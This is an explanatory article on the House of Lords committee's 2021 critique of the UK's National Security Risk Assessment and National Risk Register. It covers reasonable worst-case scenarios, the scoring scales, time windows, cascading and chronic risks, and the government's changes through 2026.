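# The House of Lords critique of the UK's National Risk Register and National Security Risk Assessment (2021)

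## How did the UK assess national risks when the Lords committee examined the system?

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the British government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country, from floods and pandemics to terrorism and cyber attacks. It is the starting point for emergency planning across government. The government also publishes a public version, the National Risk Register (NRR). In December 2021, the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning of the House of Lords, the upper house of the UK Parliament, concluded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* that the NSRA was "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it". This criticism also applies to the NRR, because the government builds it from the NSRA's scenarios and scores. A badly chosen scenario or doubtful score in the NSRA therefore carries over into the NRR, whose readers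 have less information with which to spot it.

The Lords appointed the committee on 15 October 2020, in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom chaired it. Its members included Lord Rees of Ludlow, co-founder of a Cambridge University centre for the study of extreme risks. The committee heard 85 witnesses over 29 sessions and received 99 written submissions. During the inquiry the government also let members read the NSRA at Official-Sensitive, the lower of its two security classifications (the higher is Secret). They used it to check their conclusions but did not discuss its contents, so readers in 2021 could not compare the criticism with the assessment. Readers can now do so in part, because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has released some of the annex on method and some pages of the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019).

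### One risk, from department to plan

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat (CCS), a unit of the Cabinet Office, compiled the NSRA every two years. For the 2019 edition, it merged two older assessments, one of domestic emergencies and one of wider national security risks, into a single list of about 130 risks. An influenza pandemic, listed as R95, is a useful example because the Inquiry has released the full summary page for that risk.

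Departments first looked for risks in their own policy areas. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, was responsible for pandemics. To enter the NSRA, a risk had to amount to a civil emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 or pose some other serious threat to national security. It also had to be a credible possibility within the next two years. Roger Hargreaves, the CCS's director, defended the two-year window to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee (2020) as the most useful one for planners. For hazards such as disease or flooding, the CCS generally wanted evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the coming year. At one point in the annex it mistakenly added a per cent sign to this threshold, writing 0.00001 per cent, or 1 in 10 million, instead of 0.00001. For malicious risks, it wanted credible evidence that an attacker had the will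 and the means and that the country was vulnerable.

The CCS could leave out a risk that met these criteria. It tried to avoid including several scenarios with similar consequences, and it left out risks that resembled a more likely one. It also held back some risks because evidence was lacking or the scenario was unfinished. When the 2019 edition was issued, the environment department was still developing a scenario for an emerging animal disease that could spread to people.

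Next the health department wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, the single version of the risk that everyone would then score and plan for. The committee described this as a subjective judgement, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one, and as a planning tool rather than a prediction. The CCS asked departments for a "challenging yet plausible" version, to avoid comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020) defines the scenario as the worst plausible manifestation of the risk, after excluding highly unlikely variations. That definition puts the scenario near the severe end of the range, while the committee's allows it almost anywhere between the two ends. None of the three specifies exactly how severe the scenario should be.

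For influenza, the department's worst-case scenario was something like the 1918 pandemic. In that scenario, up to half the population would fall ill, and up to a fifth of people would be off work in the peak weeks. The Cabinet Office noted that milder pandemics were more likely and that considerably worse ones were possible.

Experts then challenged the scenarios. The CCS listed ten review groups, on subjects such as cyber attacks, natural hazards, essential services and public behaviour. None had disease in its title, though there was a Human Welfare Group. According to the committee, every scenario went through this independent review, but the annex released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry refers only to the groups reviewing "the most cross-cutting risks". The CCS also encouraged departments, but did not require them, to consult academics and industry while drafting.

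Once the scenario was settled, the health department used a spreadsheet to score a long series of indicators, grouped under seven dimensions of impact. It scored each indicator from zero to five, according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm.

| Dimension | Examples of what it covered | Influenza pandemic, points out of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | deaths, casualties, evacuation, shelter | 20 of 45 |
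| Behavioural | public perception, public outrage | 9 of 10 |
| Essential services | transport, energy, water, food, health care | 56 of 125 |
| Economic | cost to the UK | 5 of 5 |
| Security | policing, criminal justice | 19 of 25 |
| International | relations with other countries | 4 of 30 |
| Environmental | damage or contamination | 0 of 5 |
| All seven | | 113 of 245 |

A maximum of 245 points implies 49 indicators, 25 of them about essential services. The human welfare score looks low for a disaster with hundreds of thousands of deaths because four of its nine indicators concern evacuation and temporary housing, which a pandemic hardly affects. The CCS ran the answers through its own scoring tool to get one overall impact score. Influenza scored five, the maximum, with fewer than half the available points, so the overall score cannot have been a simple average.

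Likelihood also got a single score, from one to five. For hazards, departments used historical data, models and expert analysis to estimate the chance of the scenario happening in the next year. For malicious risks, they weighed the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability and turned the result into a percentage, so that a terrorist attack and a flood could be plotted on the same grid.

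The committee reported that each extra point on the assessment's scales meant a tenfold increase in likelihood or impact. The government's public National Risk Register, published the year before, instead used a fivefold step for likelihood. Its impact bands rose tenfold for economic cost (£10 million, £100 million, £1 billion, £10 billion) but fivefold for deaths (8, 40, 200, 1,000). Over the four steps from one to five, tenfold increases multiply to 10,000 and fivefold increases to 625. The committee based its description of the likelihood scale on private correspondence with the Cabinet Office, so the classified and public scales may have differed. Either way, a reader who applies the tenfold figure to the 2020 register will misread its scales for likelihood and deaths.

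Departmental chief scientific advisers reviewed the completed templates. They then went to the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, to the deputy national security advisers, and to committees of officials and ministers for sign-off. The CCS plotted each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact and coloured it on a scale from green to red. Red risks were likely to need their own plans, while planners could prepare more generally for many of the others.

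The lead government department, which for influenza was again Health and Social Care, prepared the plans, and its Secretary of State was accountable for them. The same department therefore identified the pandemic risk, wrote the scenario, supplied the scores and prepared the response. Others checked the first three steps, but the CCS, whose part Hargreaves described as a "refereeing role", had no power to formally audit a department's preparedness.

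Much of the planning was based on consequences that different risks had in common, such as flooded homes or lost electricity, rather than on individual risks. The Cabinet Office identified the highest level of each consequence across the whole list of risks and set that as the level to prepare for. For deaths over a sustained period, the highest level came from influenza, at 32.8 million casualties and 820,000 deaths. The estimate for severe cold, under the same heading, was at most 3,000 deaths. Local resilience forums, the partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that plan for each area, received hard copies of the Official-Sensitive NSRA and used it to make their own assessments.

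### What the public could read

People outside those circles had the register, which added advice for households and small firms on preparing for emergencies and short accounts of what the government was doing about each kind of risk. It also left a lot out. The 2020 edition sorted risks into 38 groups and plotted each group at the average position of its members, partly to make the grid easier to use and partly because some of the risks were sensitive. This kind of average can mislead, because a group containing one catastrophic risk and one minor risk appears in the middle of the grid. Hargreaves told the committee that the overwhelming majority of the 130 risks appeared in both documents, but many of them reached the public only as part of a group. COVID-19 was missing from the 2020 grid because the government left out risks that were already happening.

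In the next edition, the Cabinet Office (2023) aligned the register with the structure and content of the NSRA for the first time since the series began in 2008. It withheld only a small number of highly sensitive details, for security or commercial reasons. Rowe, in *UK risk register digest*, dates that edition to 3 August, and Professional Security Magazine counted 89 risks in it. *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, gives the same total for the January 2025 edition. The newest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

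| Edition | Published | Number of risks |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | September 2017 | 28 of the 38 groups on the 2020 grid |
| 2020 | 18 December 2020 | 38 groups |
| 2023 | 3 August 2023 | 89 |
| 2025 | January 2025 | 89 |
| 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 95 |

The jump after 2020 should not be taken for a doubling of danger. The 2020 figure counts groups and the later ones count risks.

### The system's reputation

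Before COVID-19, hardly anyone in government seems to have thought the method had serious problems. In their foreword to the 2019 NSRA, Vallance and Madeleine Alessandri, the Deputy National Security Adviser, called the UK's approach to resilience "world-leading". At the committee's first hearing, on 25 November 2020, Hargreaves said that governments across the world regarded the NSRA process as "a gold standard" and that many countries had adopted it. He had been in his post for about six weeks, and the UK was well into the pandemic. The committee later found that the country had been clearly unprepared for it.

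Adoption abroad is decent evidence that other governments found the method practical, but much weaker evidence that the scenarios were well chosen or the scores accurate. The Cabinet Office was more cautious about the NSRA than the assessment's reputation suggests. In the 2019 edition it described several unsolved problems of method, including how to compare the likelihood of an attack with that of a natural hazard, and advised readers not to base decisions only on a risk's position or colour on the grid. In January 2021, while the Lords were still taking evidence, the CCS commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out an external review of the method. Lord Arbuthnot was blunter, saying "We thought we were well prepared" when the House of Lords (2023) debated his committee's report.

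The government had by then replied, on 17 March 2022. In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the Cabinet Office agreed with the spirit of the report, accepted many of its recommendations and promised to consider others. It refused two: a legal duty on operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited continuity plans, and pay for volunteers who miss work during an emergency. Neither concerned how the NSRA measured risk.

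## Why could one scenario and two scores per risk mislead planners?

That measurement performed poorly when COVID-19 arrived soon after the 2019 edition. The 2017 register had listed pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases as separate risks. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee pointed out that the government rated both four out of five for likelihood but gave them very different scenarios. In the influenza scenario, up to half the population fell ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died. In the scenario for emerging diseases, which included new coronaviruses, several thousand people fell ill and up to 100 died. By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19.

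The committee described the 100 deaths as "previously projected by the Government", which is slightly unfair because the scenarios were not meant as predictions. But that only partly excuses the figure, because the scenario was supposed to be severe and the real disease killed more than 1,600 times as many people.

Planners had prepared for an influenza pandemic with a larger death toll than COVID-19 caused, but not for a different kind of pandemic that called for mass testing and isolation. Hargreaves told the committee that there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would mean influenza. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, called the attention to influenza "monomaniacal". Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, said that the need for community testing should have been foreseeable, yet the government stopped it in March 2020 because it lacked capacity. Baroness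 Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, later blamed the inadequate test and trace system on "flawed pandemic planning" in her statement on the inquiry's *Module 2 Report*.

But a better scenario might not have been enough. In February 2016, officials rehearsed a large British outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. Its lessons covered self-isolation, protective equipment and community sampling, all of which mattered four years later. The same year, Exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic and showed that the UK's plans could not cope with a severe one. The committee concluded that the government had not carried out Cygnus's central lessons by the time COVID-19 arrived, so planners had neglected even some of the preparations for the pandemic they expected.

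### One point for a whole range of outcomes

Three current and former Government Chief Scientific Advisers suggested to the committee that some risks needed several scenarios. Sir John Beddington spoke of "enormous variation" between the very worst case, the reasonable worst case and the most probable one. Sir Mark Walport thought "more of a scenario approach" within each risk might be better. Vallance was more guarded and said the question needed more attention. Their evidence carries some weight because the Chief Scientific Adviser reviews the finished assessment, so all three had more reason to defend the method than to criticise it.

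The engineers whom the CCS had brought in to review the method came to a similar view in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*. They consulted more than 130 stakeholders in departments, local resilience forums and other public bodies. They found that the 2019 method appeared to assume that general capabilities built for the severe version of a risk would also let the country manage the milder and more probable versions. The Academy wanted planners to challenge this assumption because different versions of a risk can need different responses, as influenza and COVID-19 did.

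A single scenario can also hide how likely a risk is overall. Suppose a department describes one kind of dam failure with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and nine other kinds are equally likely and just as harmful. The yearly chance of a serious dam failure is then about 1 in 100. On a scale where each point means a tenfold increase in likelihood, that scores one point higher than the failure the department described.

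### Uncertain likelihoods

Many of the likelihoods being scored are also poorly known. The committee reported that the uncertainty can span at least a factor of ten. A factor of ten is a whole point on a scale with tenfold steps, and more than a point on the public register's scale, which has fivefold steps. On that scale, a risk with a yearly chance somewhere between 0.9 and 9 per cent could belong at two, three or four out of five.

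Malicious risks are the hardest to score because there are few statistics on them. The Royal Academy of Engineering added that these risks change quickly, so even recent experience may be a poor guide. Vallance warned that calculating likelihood differently for malicious and non-malicious risks could produce "a potentially skewed planning and funding system". He also cautioned decision makers against judging how much attention a risk deserves directly from the likelihood-impact matrix. Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, worried that people focus on the low likelihood of very rare disasters and forget that the impact may be too large to ignore.

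The committee concluded that the matrix "may be misleading and lead to a false sense of confidence". This seems right about neighbouring risks, because a one-point difference in likelihood means little if each likelihood is uncertain by a factor of ten. It is less convincing about risks at opposite ends of the scale. Four tenfold steps separate their likelihoods by a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold error in either direction would not change their order. The NSRA also described the uncertainty for each risk, but a reader who looked only at the matrix would not have seen it.

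### Does averaging hide the worst harm?

Beddington also told the committee that the overall impact score was an average across several dimensions and was not meaningful. In an invented example, Risk A scores five for human welfare and one on the other six dimensions, while Risk B scores two on all seven. Risk B has the higher average, even though Risk A scores much higher for human welfare.

| | Human welfare | Each of the other six | Average of the scores | Score for the average harm |
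|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5 | 1 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Risk B | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Risk A has a lower average score than Risk B, although its harm to human welfare is a thousand times greater if each point means a tenfold increase. (With the fivefold steps that the public register used for deaths, it would be 125 times greater.) This happens because the scores are logarithms. On a tenfold scale, a five stands for 100,000 units of harm, a two for 100 and a one for 10. Averaging Risk A's harm itself gives (100,000 + 6 × 10) ÷ 7, or about 14,300 units, which corresponds to a score of 4.2. Averaging the scores instead understates the total harm, because the six low scores pull down the average.

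But the CCS does not seem to have worked this way in 2019, when influenza got the maximum impact score with fewer than half the available points. Averaging within each of the seven dimensions and then across them would have given it only 2.6. Beddington left his post in 2013, so he may have been describing an older version of the method. The Royal Academy of Engineering wrote that the dimension scores "are combined" but gave no formula.

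The current rule appears to avoid the problem. In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK Government describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions, and under a rule like that Risk A should score at or near five. Beddington also wanted the government to publish more of the separate impacts. That request still applies whatever the formula, because planners cannot tell from a single five whether to expect mass casualties or a financial crash.

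### When one failure causes another

In 2019 departments could note linked risks, such as a storm and the flood it causes, and compound risks, such as heavy snow during a fuel shortage, but the CCS scored only single events.

The method still captured some cascading risks. A department assessing a power cut also had to score the effects on water, transport and health care, so it could count the knock-on failures it knew about, but not links that it had overlooked or that ran through another department's systems. The method also did not capture how one failure can hamper the response to another. For example, a power cut can stop both the water pumps and the fuel pumps that the water tankers need.

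Jim Hall, a professor of climate and environmental risks at Oxford, gave the committee evidence of how common such links are. In work for the National Infrastructure Commission, 40 per cent of the electricity failures his team tested led to failures in other infrastructure. In an analysis for the Environment Agency, 15 per cent of homes were at risk of flooding, but 60 per cent depended on infrastructure that was at risk. At least 45 per cent of homes are therefore outside the areas at risk but could still lose a service because of a flood elsewhere.

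The electricity figure probably comes from a study that Raghav Pant and colleagues at Oxford completed in April 2020, which the Royal Academy of Engineering describes as one of its case studies. They simulated failures at one point at a time in electricity and digital communications networks and followed the effects into water, rail and road networks, without considering what caused the first failure. Data on the real connections were scarce, so they assumed many of them, mostly by linking assets that were close together. The 40 per cent figure therefore depends partly on those assumptions. It also counts how many failures spread without measuring the damage they did. The flood figure needs similar care, because no single flood would hit all the infrastructure at risk. Even so, both results make it hard to defend a method that leaves combinations unscored.

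Pointing out this gap is much easier than filling it. Ian Lisk of the Met Office told the committee that linked risks were "not a nut that any country has cracked". Hall answered that computer models of connected systems can at least find the weak points. This seems a reasonable place to start, particularly for power and water, where the links are physical and engineers can map them.

### More scenarios in a shorter document

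The committee proposed replacing the NSRA with a "National Security Risk and Resilience Assessment". It wanted several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms, and some cascade scenarios based on models of infrastructure. It also wanted the document to focus on common consequences and include a shorter list of risks that are very severe or need special plans. A second matrix would plot impact against vulnerability.

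The committee also wanted to group risks by how governments need to manage them, using a scheme by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn. Renn sorts risks into six classes, named after figures in Greek mythology, using nine indicators that include how reversible the harm is, how long it takes to appear and how fairly it is distributed.

| Class | What the risks have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
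| Sword of Damocles | High impact, low probability | Nuclear energy |
| Cyclops | High impact, very uncertain likelihood | Earthquakes |
| Pythia | Impact and likelihood both highly uncertain | Interference in ecosystems |
| Pandora's box | Uncertain, but lasting, widespread and irreversible | Organic pollutants |
| Cassandra | High impact and likelihood, but delayed harm | Climate change |
| Medusa | Little harm, but much public fear | Mobile phone radiation |

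Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use versions of this scheme. It improves on the matrix by classifying risks partly by how much is known about them. An earthquake and a chemical plant accident might share a square on the matrix, but only the earthquake would be a Cyclops, so a planner would know to distrust its likelihood score. Not all of the scheme suits the NSRA. The Medusa class would be nearly empty, because a risk that does little harm should not meet the NSRA's impact threshold.

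Assessing more scenarios would lengthen the NSRA, but the committee also complained that it was "too long to be a useful document" and grew with each edition. Lord Ricketts, a former National Security Adviser, had the same concern about the public register's length and doubted that its 38 entries gave much guidance on priorities. The 2019 NSRA had about 130 risks and 49 impact indicators, or some 6,400 impact scores. Three scenarios for every risk would raise that to about 19,000.

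The committee's answer was a web-based version in which readers could find what they needed. That would help readers but would not reduce the work of the departments that fill in the scores. The Royal Academy of Engineering admitted that good scenarios can take a lot of data and expert time, and wanted them included in the NSRA only "where appropriate". That restriction largely resolves the conflict. A second scenario is worth having if it would call for a different response, as a coronavirus scenario would have in 2019. If it differs only in size, a line giving the range of sizes may be enough.

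Planning around common consequences could shorten the document further. The statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman suggested working "bottom up" from the immediate impacts, which are often similar whatever the cause. The Cabinet Office replied in 2022 that the National Resilience Planning Assumptions already did this by pooling the impacts of every risk in the NSRA. This is correct, and the committee had itself called the assumptions one way of working out what the country needs. But the pool depends on the scenarios, so if none requires mass contact tracing, the pool will leave it out. Planners also take the highest level of each consequence separately, so they can prepare for the worst power cut and the worst water shortage without asking whether they could manage both at once.

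A measure of vulnerability or preparedness can also mislead planners if officials misjudge their own readiness. The Academy suggested plotting impact against preparedness, with likelihood as a secondary matter, and tried the idea on a flooding scenario with participants from the environment department and the Environment Agency. This would make gaps in planning easier to see if officials judged their readiness accurately, but in 2019 they might have overestimated it. That year the Global Health Security Index ranked the UK second in the world for its health security capabilities, and Hargreaves said that the country had been "very well prepared for pandemic flu". An official who trusted those judgements would have rated the UK as well prepared for influenza, although the findings of Exercise Cygnus gave reason not to.

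### What changed after the report

The Cabinet Office agreed to include several scenarios where they would reduce uncertainty and where the impacts and the response would differ. It promised to consider Renn's classes and a more focused approach to vulnerability. For cascading risks, it offered a series of exercises after each NSRA was finished to explore how risks might combine, which was less than the committee had asked for. The exercises could reveal missed links, but the findings could not affect the scores until the next update.

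The Royal Academy of Engineering had made 13 recommendations, including a range of scenarios for each risk and a cross-government study of how risks depend on one another. It later wrote that the government had adopted many of them in the 2021/22 NSRA, but its source was the government's own reply. The Cabinet Office called the Academy's review "semi-independent", and Hall, who had given evidence to the Lords, sat on the group that guided it, so the Academy's agreement with the committee partly reflects the same expert's views.

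The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which examined the planning before COVID-19 in its first report, *Module 1* (2024), had a better view of the evidence, at least for pandemics. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents NHS trusts, the inquiry found that officials had relied too much on the influenza scenario and had planned to deal with the disease's impact rather than prevent its spread. They had also not adequately considered connected risks and a possible "domino effect". The inquiry agreed almost completely with the Lords on scenarios, recommending that the UK government and the devolved administrations move away from relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range.

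The government has only partly addressed this criticism. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register still described risks as reasonable worst-case scenarios, as does the 2026 guide. The guide does include some variants, such as separate entries for tidal, river and surface water flooding and two for power outages. Its matrix has eight such extra entries, and the UK Government counts the same number of "linked scenarios" in the register. If these are the same eight, "linked" refers to versions of one risk rather than to cascades.

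The pandemic entry is now broader and covers an unknown pathogen, "disease X", with an impact of five and a likelihood of four. As in the 2017 influenza scenario, up to half the population falls ill, though the guide warns that the true share could be higher or lower. A separate health security risk assessment by UKHSA, the UK's health security agency, has more of the variety that the Inquiry wanted, with one scenario for a new coronavirus and another for influenza.

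Cascades now seem to affect the scores of individual risks more than before. The government raised the impact score of a water infrastructure failure to five after further analysis found much worse effects on essential services. It also used lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to revise the entry for a national power outage, which can bring down water, communications and transport. Whether combinations of separate emergencies are assessed still depends on the initiative of the people writing the entries. In a written parliamentary answer, *National Security* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that policy makers "are encouraged" to identify linked and compound risks at every update.

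## What did a two-year window leave out?

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee also thought the NSRA's two-year window was too short. It said the likelihood scores covered the same two years, although for hazards, departments estimated the likelihood over the next year only. The short window was fairly new. In the 2017 public register, the government had judged the likelihood of a pandemic over five years.

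Hargreaves told the committee that the shorter the period, "the more nuanced a story we can construct about the risk". He said the direction of a risk becomes less certain over longer periods. Vallance disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Lord Harris of Haringey, chair of the National Preparedness Commission, said the NSRA missed long-term issues. Carina Fearnley, another witness, said the short window left some hazards out altogether.

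Hargreaves and Vallance were partly talking about different things. Hargreaves was concerned with how well officials can describe a risk, and he was surely right that they can describe next year's risks better than the next decade's. But an accurate description of the next two years' risks can still lead to a bad decision about something that takes five years to build.

The committee sided with Vallance. It concluded that the two-year window led officials to underrate rare risks and chronic risks, and that it would leave their assessments of fast-changing risks out of date.

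### Rare but severe risks

If a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening every year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Steady yearly chance | Over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

If one risk is roughly ten times as likely as another and both have a steady likelihood from year to year, moving from a two-year window to a five-year one multiplies both likelihoods by about 2.5, and the ratio between them barely changes. A longer window therefore does not change the order of steady risks, however rare they are. Many of them would score a point higher for likelihood, but that means little when they all move in the same direction.

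A longer window might add more risks to the list. If the CCS had applied its usual threshold for hazards, a 1 in 100,000 chance, to five years instead of one, a hazard with a yearly chance of 1 in 500,000 would have qualified. That would help with very rare disasters, but it would also lengthen a document that the committee already found too long.

The better argument for assessing rare risks over a longer period is that preparations can last much longer than two years. A flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 39 per cent chance of happening at least once during the life of a flood wall that stands for 50 years. An official who sees only the two-year figure of 2 per cent could easily decide that the wall is a waste of money. But if the risk is steady, anyone who knows the yearly chance can work out the chance over any period, so the two-year window is mostly a fault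 of presentation.

### Risks that grow

The window matters much more when a risk is growing. Researchers on a digital identity programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, told the committee that officials should also examine the "velocity of a risk", meaning how fast it changes. They said that failing to recognise how quickly an unlikely risk can become likely was "a significant blind spot".

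The next table, again with invented figures, compares a steady risk with three that start lower and grow.

| Yearly chance | Over 2 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 0.15% | 0.30% | 0.75% |
| 0.1%, growing by half each year | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| 0.1%, doubling each year | 0.30% | 3.1% |
| 0.1%, tripling each year | 0.40% | 11.7% |

Over two years, the doubling risk and the steady risk are equally likely. Over five, the doubling risk is about four times as likely as the steady one. A two-year window can therefore cause mistakes, because an official who saw only the two-year figures would have no reason to treat the two risks differently.

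The table also supports Hargreaves, though. Suppose officials know that a risk is growing but cannot tell whether it grows by half, doubles or triples each year. Their two-year estimates would range only from 0.25 to 0.4 per cent, but their five-year estimates would range from 1.3 to 11.7 per cent, a ninefold difference. A fifteen-year estimate would also require a guess about when the growth will stop, because a yearly chance that starts at 0.1 per cent and keeps doubling passes 100 per cent in the eleventh year.

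So the forecast is least reliable where the length of the window matters most, but that is a weak reason for stopping at two years. Even the lowest five-year estimate for the growing risk, 1.3 per cent, is well above the steady risk's 0.75 per cent. A five-year assessment would therefore rank the growing risk first despite the vague estimate, while a two-year assessment could rank it last, even with a precise one.

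More frequent updates would also help, since a risk that doubles every year quadruples between two-yearly assessments. Airmic, an association of insurance and risk managers, wanted the government to update both the NSRA and the register more often. The Institute of Risk Management wanted a "live" document. Gideon Henderson, chief scientific adviser at the environment department, agreed that officials should keep inspecting risks but warned that without a regular deadline nothing forces them to act. Updates also detect growth only after it has happened, whereas planners need five years' warning if a countermeasure takes five years to develop.

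Lord Rees made a similar point in the Lords debate on the report, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). He said two years is not enough when threats may be rising every year, "as they surely are for engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks", and suggested planning on a scale of perhaps 20 years.

### Chronic risks

A likelihood score is of little use for chronic risks, whatever period it covers. Antimicrobial resistance is already happening, so its likelihood is 100 per cent over either two years or fifteen. A planner would rather know how fast the damage is building up, when it will become hard to reverse and which sudden emergencies it will make worse.

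A longer window helps officials assess the impact of a chronic risk. Two years of slow damage can look minor beside a flood or an explosion, even if the damage over several decades is far greater. But officials would still need a different method, because the NSRA's scenarios describe events and a chronic risk may never produce a discrete event.

### The volcano that was not on the list

The committee's example of a neglected risk was Eyjafjallajökull, an Icelandic volcano that erupted for 39 days in April and May 2010. Ash spread over much of Europe. Because ash can damage aircraft engines, authorities closed 300 airports in 12 countries between 15 and 21 April. The closures affected 7 million passengers and cost airlines $1.7 billion. Volcanoes did not appear in the UK's 2008 register or in the 2010 edition, which the government had published the month before the eruption.

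The evidence suggests that volcanic ash was left out because nobody had considered it, rather than because of short-sightedness about rare events. Beddington, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser at the time, told the committee that Icelandic eruptions are frequent, yet "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland". A two-year window is long enough to include a frequent event. Harmful eruptions were rarer, since they also needed plenty of ash and a wind towards Europe. A longer window would have raised the estimated chance of one only if somebody had been estimating it.

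The committee then discussed "black swans", a term it applied to, among others, events that are nearly impossible to foresee. The label does not suit an eruption in a country known for them. The committee was more convincing when it said that the UK's process was poor at assessing risks that the UK had not experienced directly. It also thought that the lack of preparation had contributed to an excessive closure of airspace.

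A longer window did not help with COVID-19 either. The government was already looking five years ahead in 2017, but it made a mistake in its scenario for new infectious diseases.

### Five years, fifteen years and the government's answer

The committee wanted the NSRA to look five years ahead, with officials reassessing every risk annually and fast-changing ones more often. It also wanted a fifteen-year assessment of the most significant risks, chronic risks, low-likelihood risks and risks with unpredictable timing.

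In its March 2022 reply, the Cabinet Office agreed to assess risks over periods of up to five years "where appropriate", except for malicious risks, where it said uncertainty became "unacceptably high beyond 2 years". It promised to update the NSRA continuously, starting with the risks that most needed it, and to assess chronic risks separately, with their own method. It did not respond to the proposal for fifteen-year assessments. The closest thing in the reply was a Government Office for Science project on how long-term trends, such as an ageing population and climate change, might alter the risks in the NSRA or create new ones.

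The government made its main change in the 2023 register, when it extended the window for non-malicious risks from two years to five. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, welcomed the increase. In its 2026 guide, the government still uses five years for these risks and two for malicious ones, because it says malicious threats "can change much more quickly".

That explanation is odd, because fast change was the committee's reason for looking further ahead. The longer window now applies to floods and accidents, many of which are fairly steady, but not to deliberate attacks, including the cyberattacks and engineered pandemics that worried Lord Rees. Some hazards do grow, however. Climate change has made heatwaves more likely, for example, so five years could be a better window than two for assessing them.

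Using two windows has also made malicious and non-malicious risks harder to compare. The government plots both on one matrix with one set of likelihood bands, in which 1 to 5 per cent scores three and 5 to 25 per cent scores four. If a flood and a cyber attack each have a steady yearly chance of 2 per cent, the flood scores four because its chance over five years is 9.6 per cent, while the attack scores three because its chance over two years is 4 per cent. The guide presents the shared scales as a way to compare threats accurately, but they put these two equally likely events in different columns. Vallance had warned about this kind of distortion. A reader can compare the two risks by first converting both to a yearly chance.

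The public register has not become a yearly publication either. The 2025 edition came out about 17 months after the 2023 edition, and the 2026 edition about 18 months after that. The classified NSRA may change more often, since the government describes its assessment of risks as a dynamic process.

### A separate analysis for slow risks

The promised work on chronic risks took longer, and the government published it on 8 July 2025 as the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, its first dedicated assessment of medium-term and long-term risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science produced the analysis, which lists 26 risks under seven themes, from climate change and antimicrobial resistance to fraud and skills shortages. Only 25 have a published entry, because the government was still reviewing its analysis of end-to-end encryption.

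The UK Government gave these risks no likelihood scores because it judged that probabilities work less well for systemic, lasting problems. Officials first gathered evidence on the current state of each risk and had other departments and academics challenge it. They then used existing government scenarios and workshops to consider how each risk might develop. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. Each entry sets out the evidence, some vulnerabilities and possible countermeasures, followed by short-term trends and longer-term uncertainties.

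This suits chronic risks better than a fifteen-year likelihood score would. The analysis also covers a longer period in one respect, because it includes a workshop exercise in which organisations combine several risks and follow the consequences for up to 20 years. But the exercise leaves the long-term thinking to the reader, and most entries do not indicate when the longer-term changes might come. The committee had also wanted a fifteen-year view of rare and highly significant acute risks, such as a national power failure, which an analysis confined to chronic risks cannot provide.

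The government called the analysis "a snapshot in time" and planned a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029. None had appeared by July 2026, when the Cabinet Office still recommended using the 2025 analysis alongside the register (*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, 2026). At each update of the NSRA, departments must provide evidence of how chronic risks worsen the acute risks they are responsible for. That requirement may improve planning more than the analysis does, because it brings slow changes into the scores that planners already use.

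### Is artificial intelligence a chronic risk?

The UK Government grouped AI with climate change as a chronic risk in a 2023 policy paper, and did so again in the 2025 register and the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. In the 2026 guide, it defines chronic risks as challenges that "gradually erode the economy, security, or way of life over many years".

Some effects of AI fit that definition well. The entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers biased decisions, lost jobs, falling tax revenue and the concentration of power in a few companies, all of which could build up over years. The word "gradually" is harder to defend. According to the entry, the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, or grows eight- to sixteenfold a year. That figure comes from a 2023 review, and danger does not necessarily rise in step with computing power. Still, a risk that depends on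 anything growing nearly that fast needs to be assessed more than once per Parliament.

AI can also make sudden emergencies worse. *Are we ready?*, published by a later House of Lords committee in November 2026, notes that the director of MI5, the domestic security service, has said AI is "supercharging" risks from cyber attacks to biological weapons. The government deals with this under each acute risk that AI affects. Its 2026 guide, for instance, describes how AI can automate cyber attacks and let less skilled attackers carry them out. This seems sensible where AI worsens a risk already in the register.

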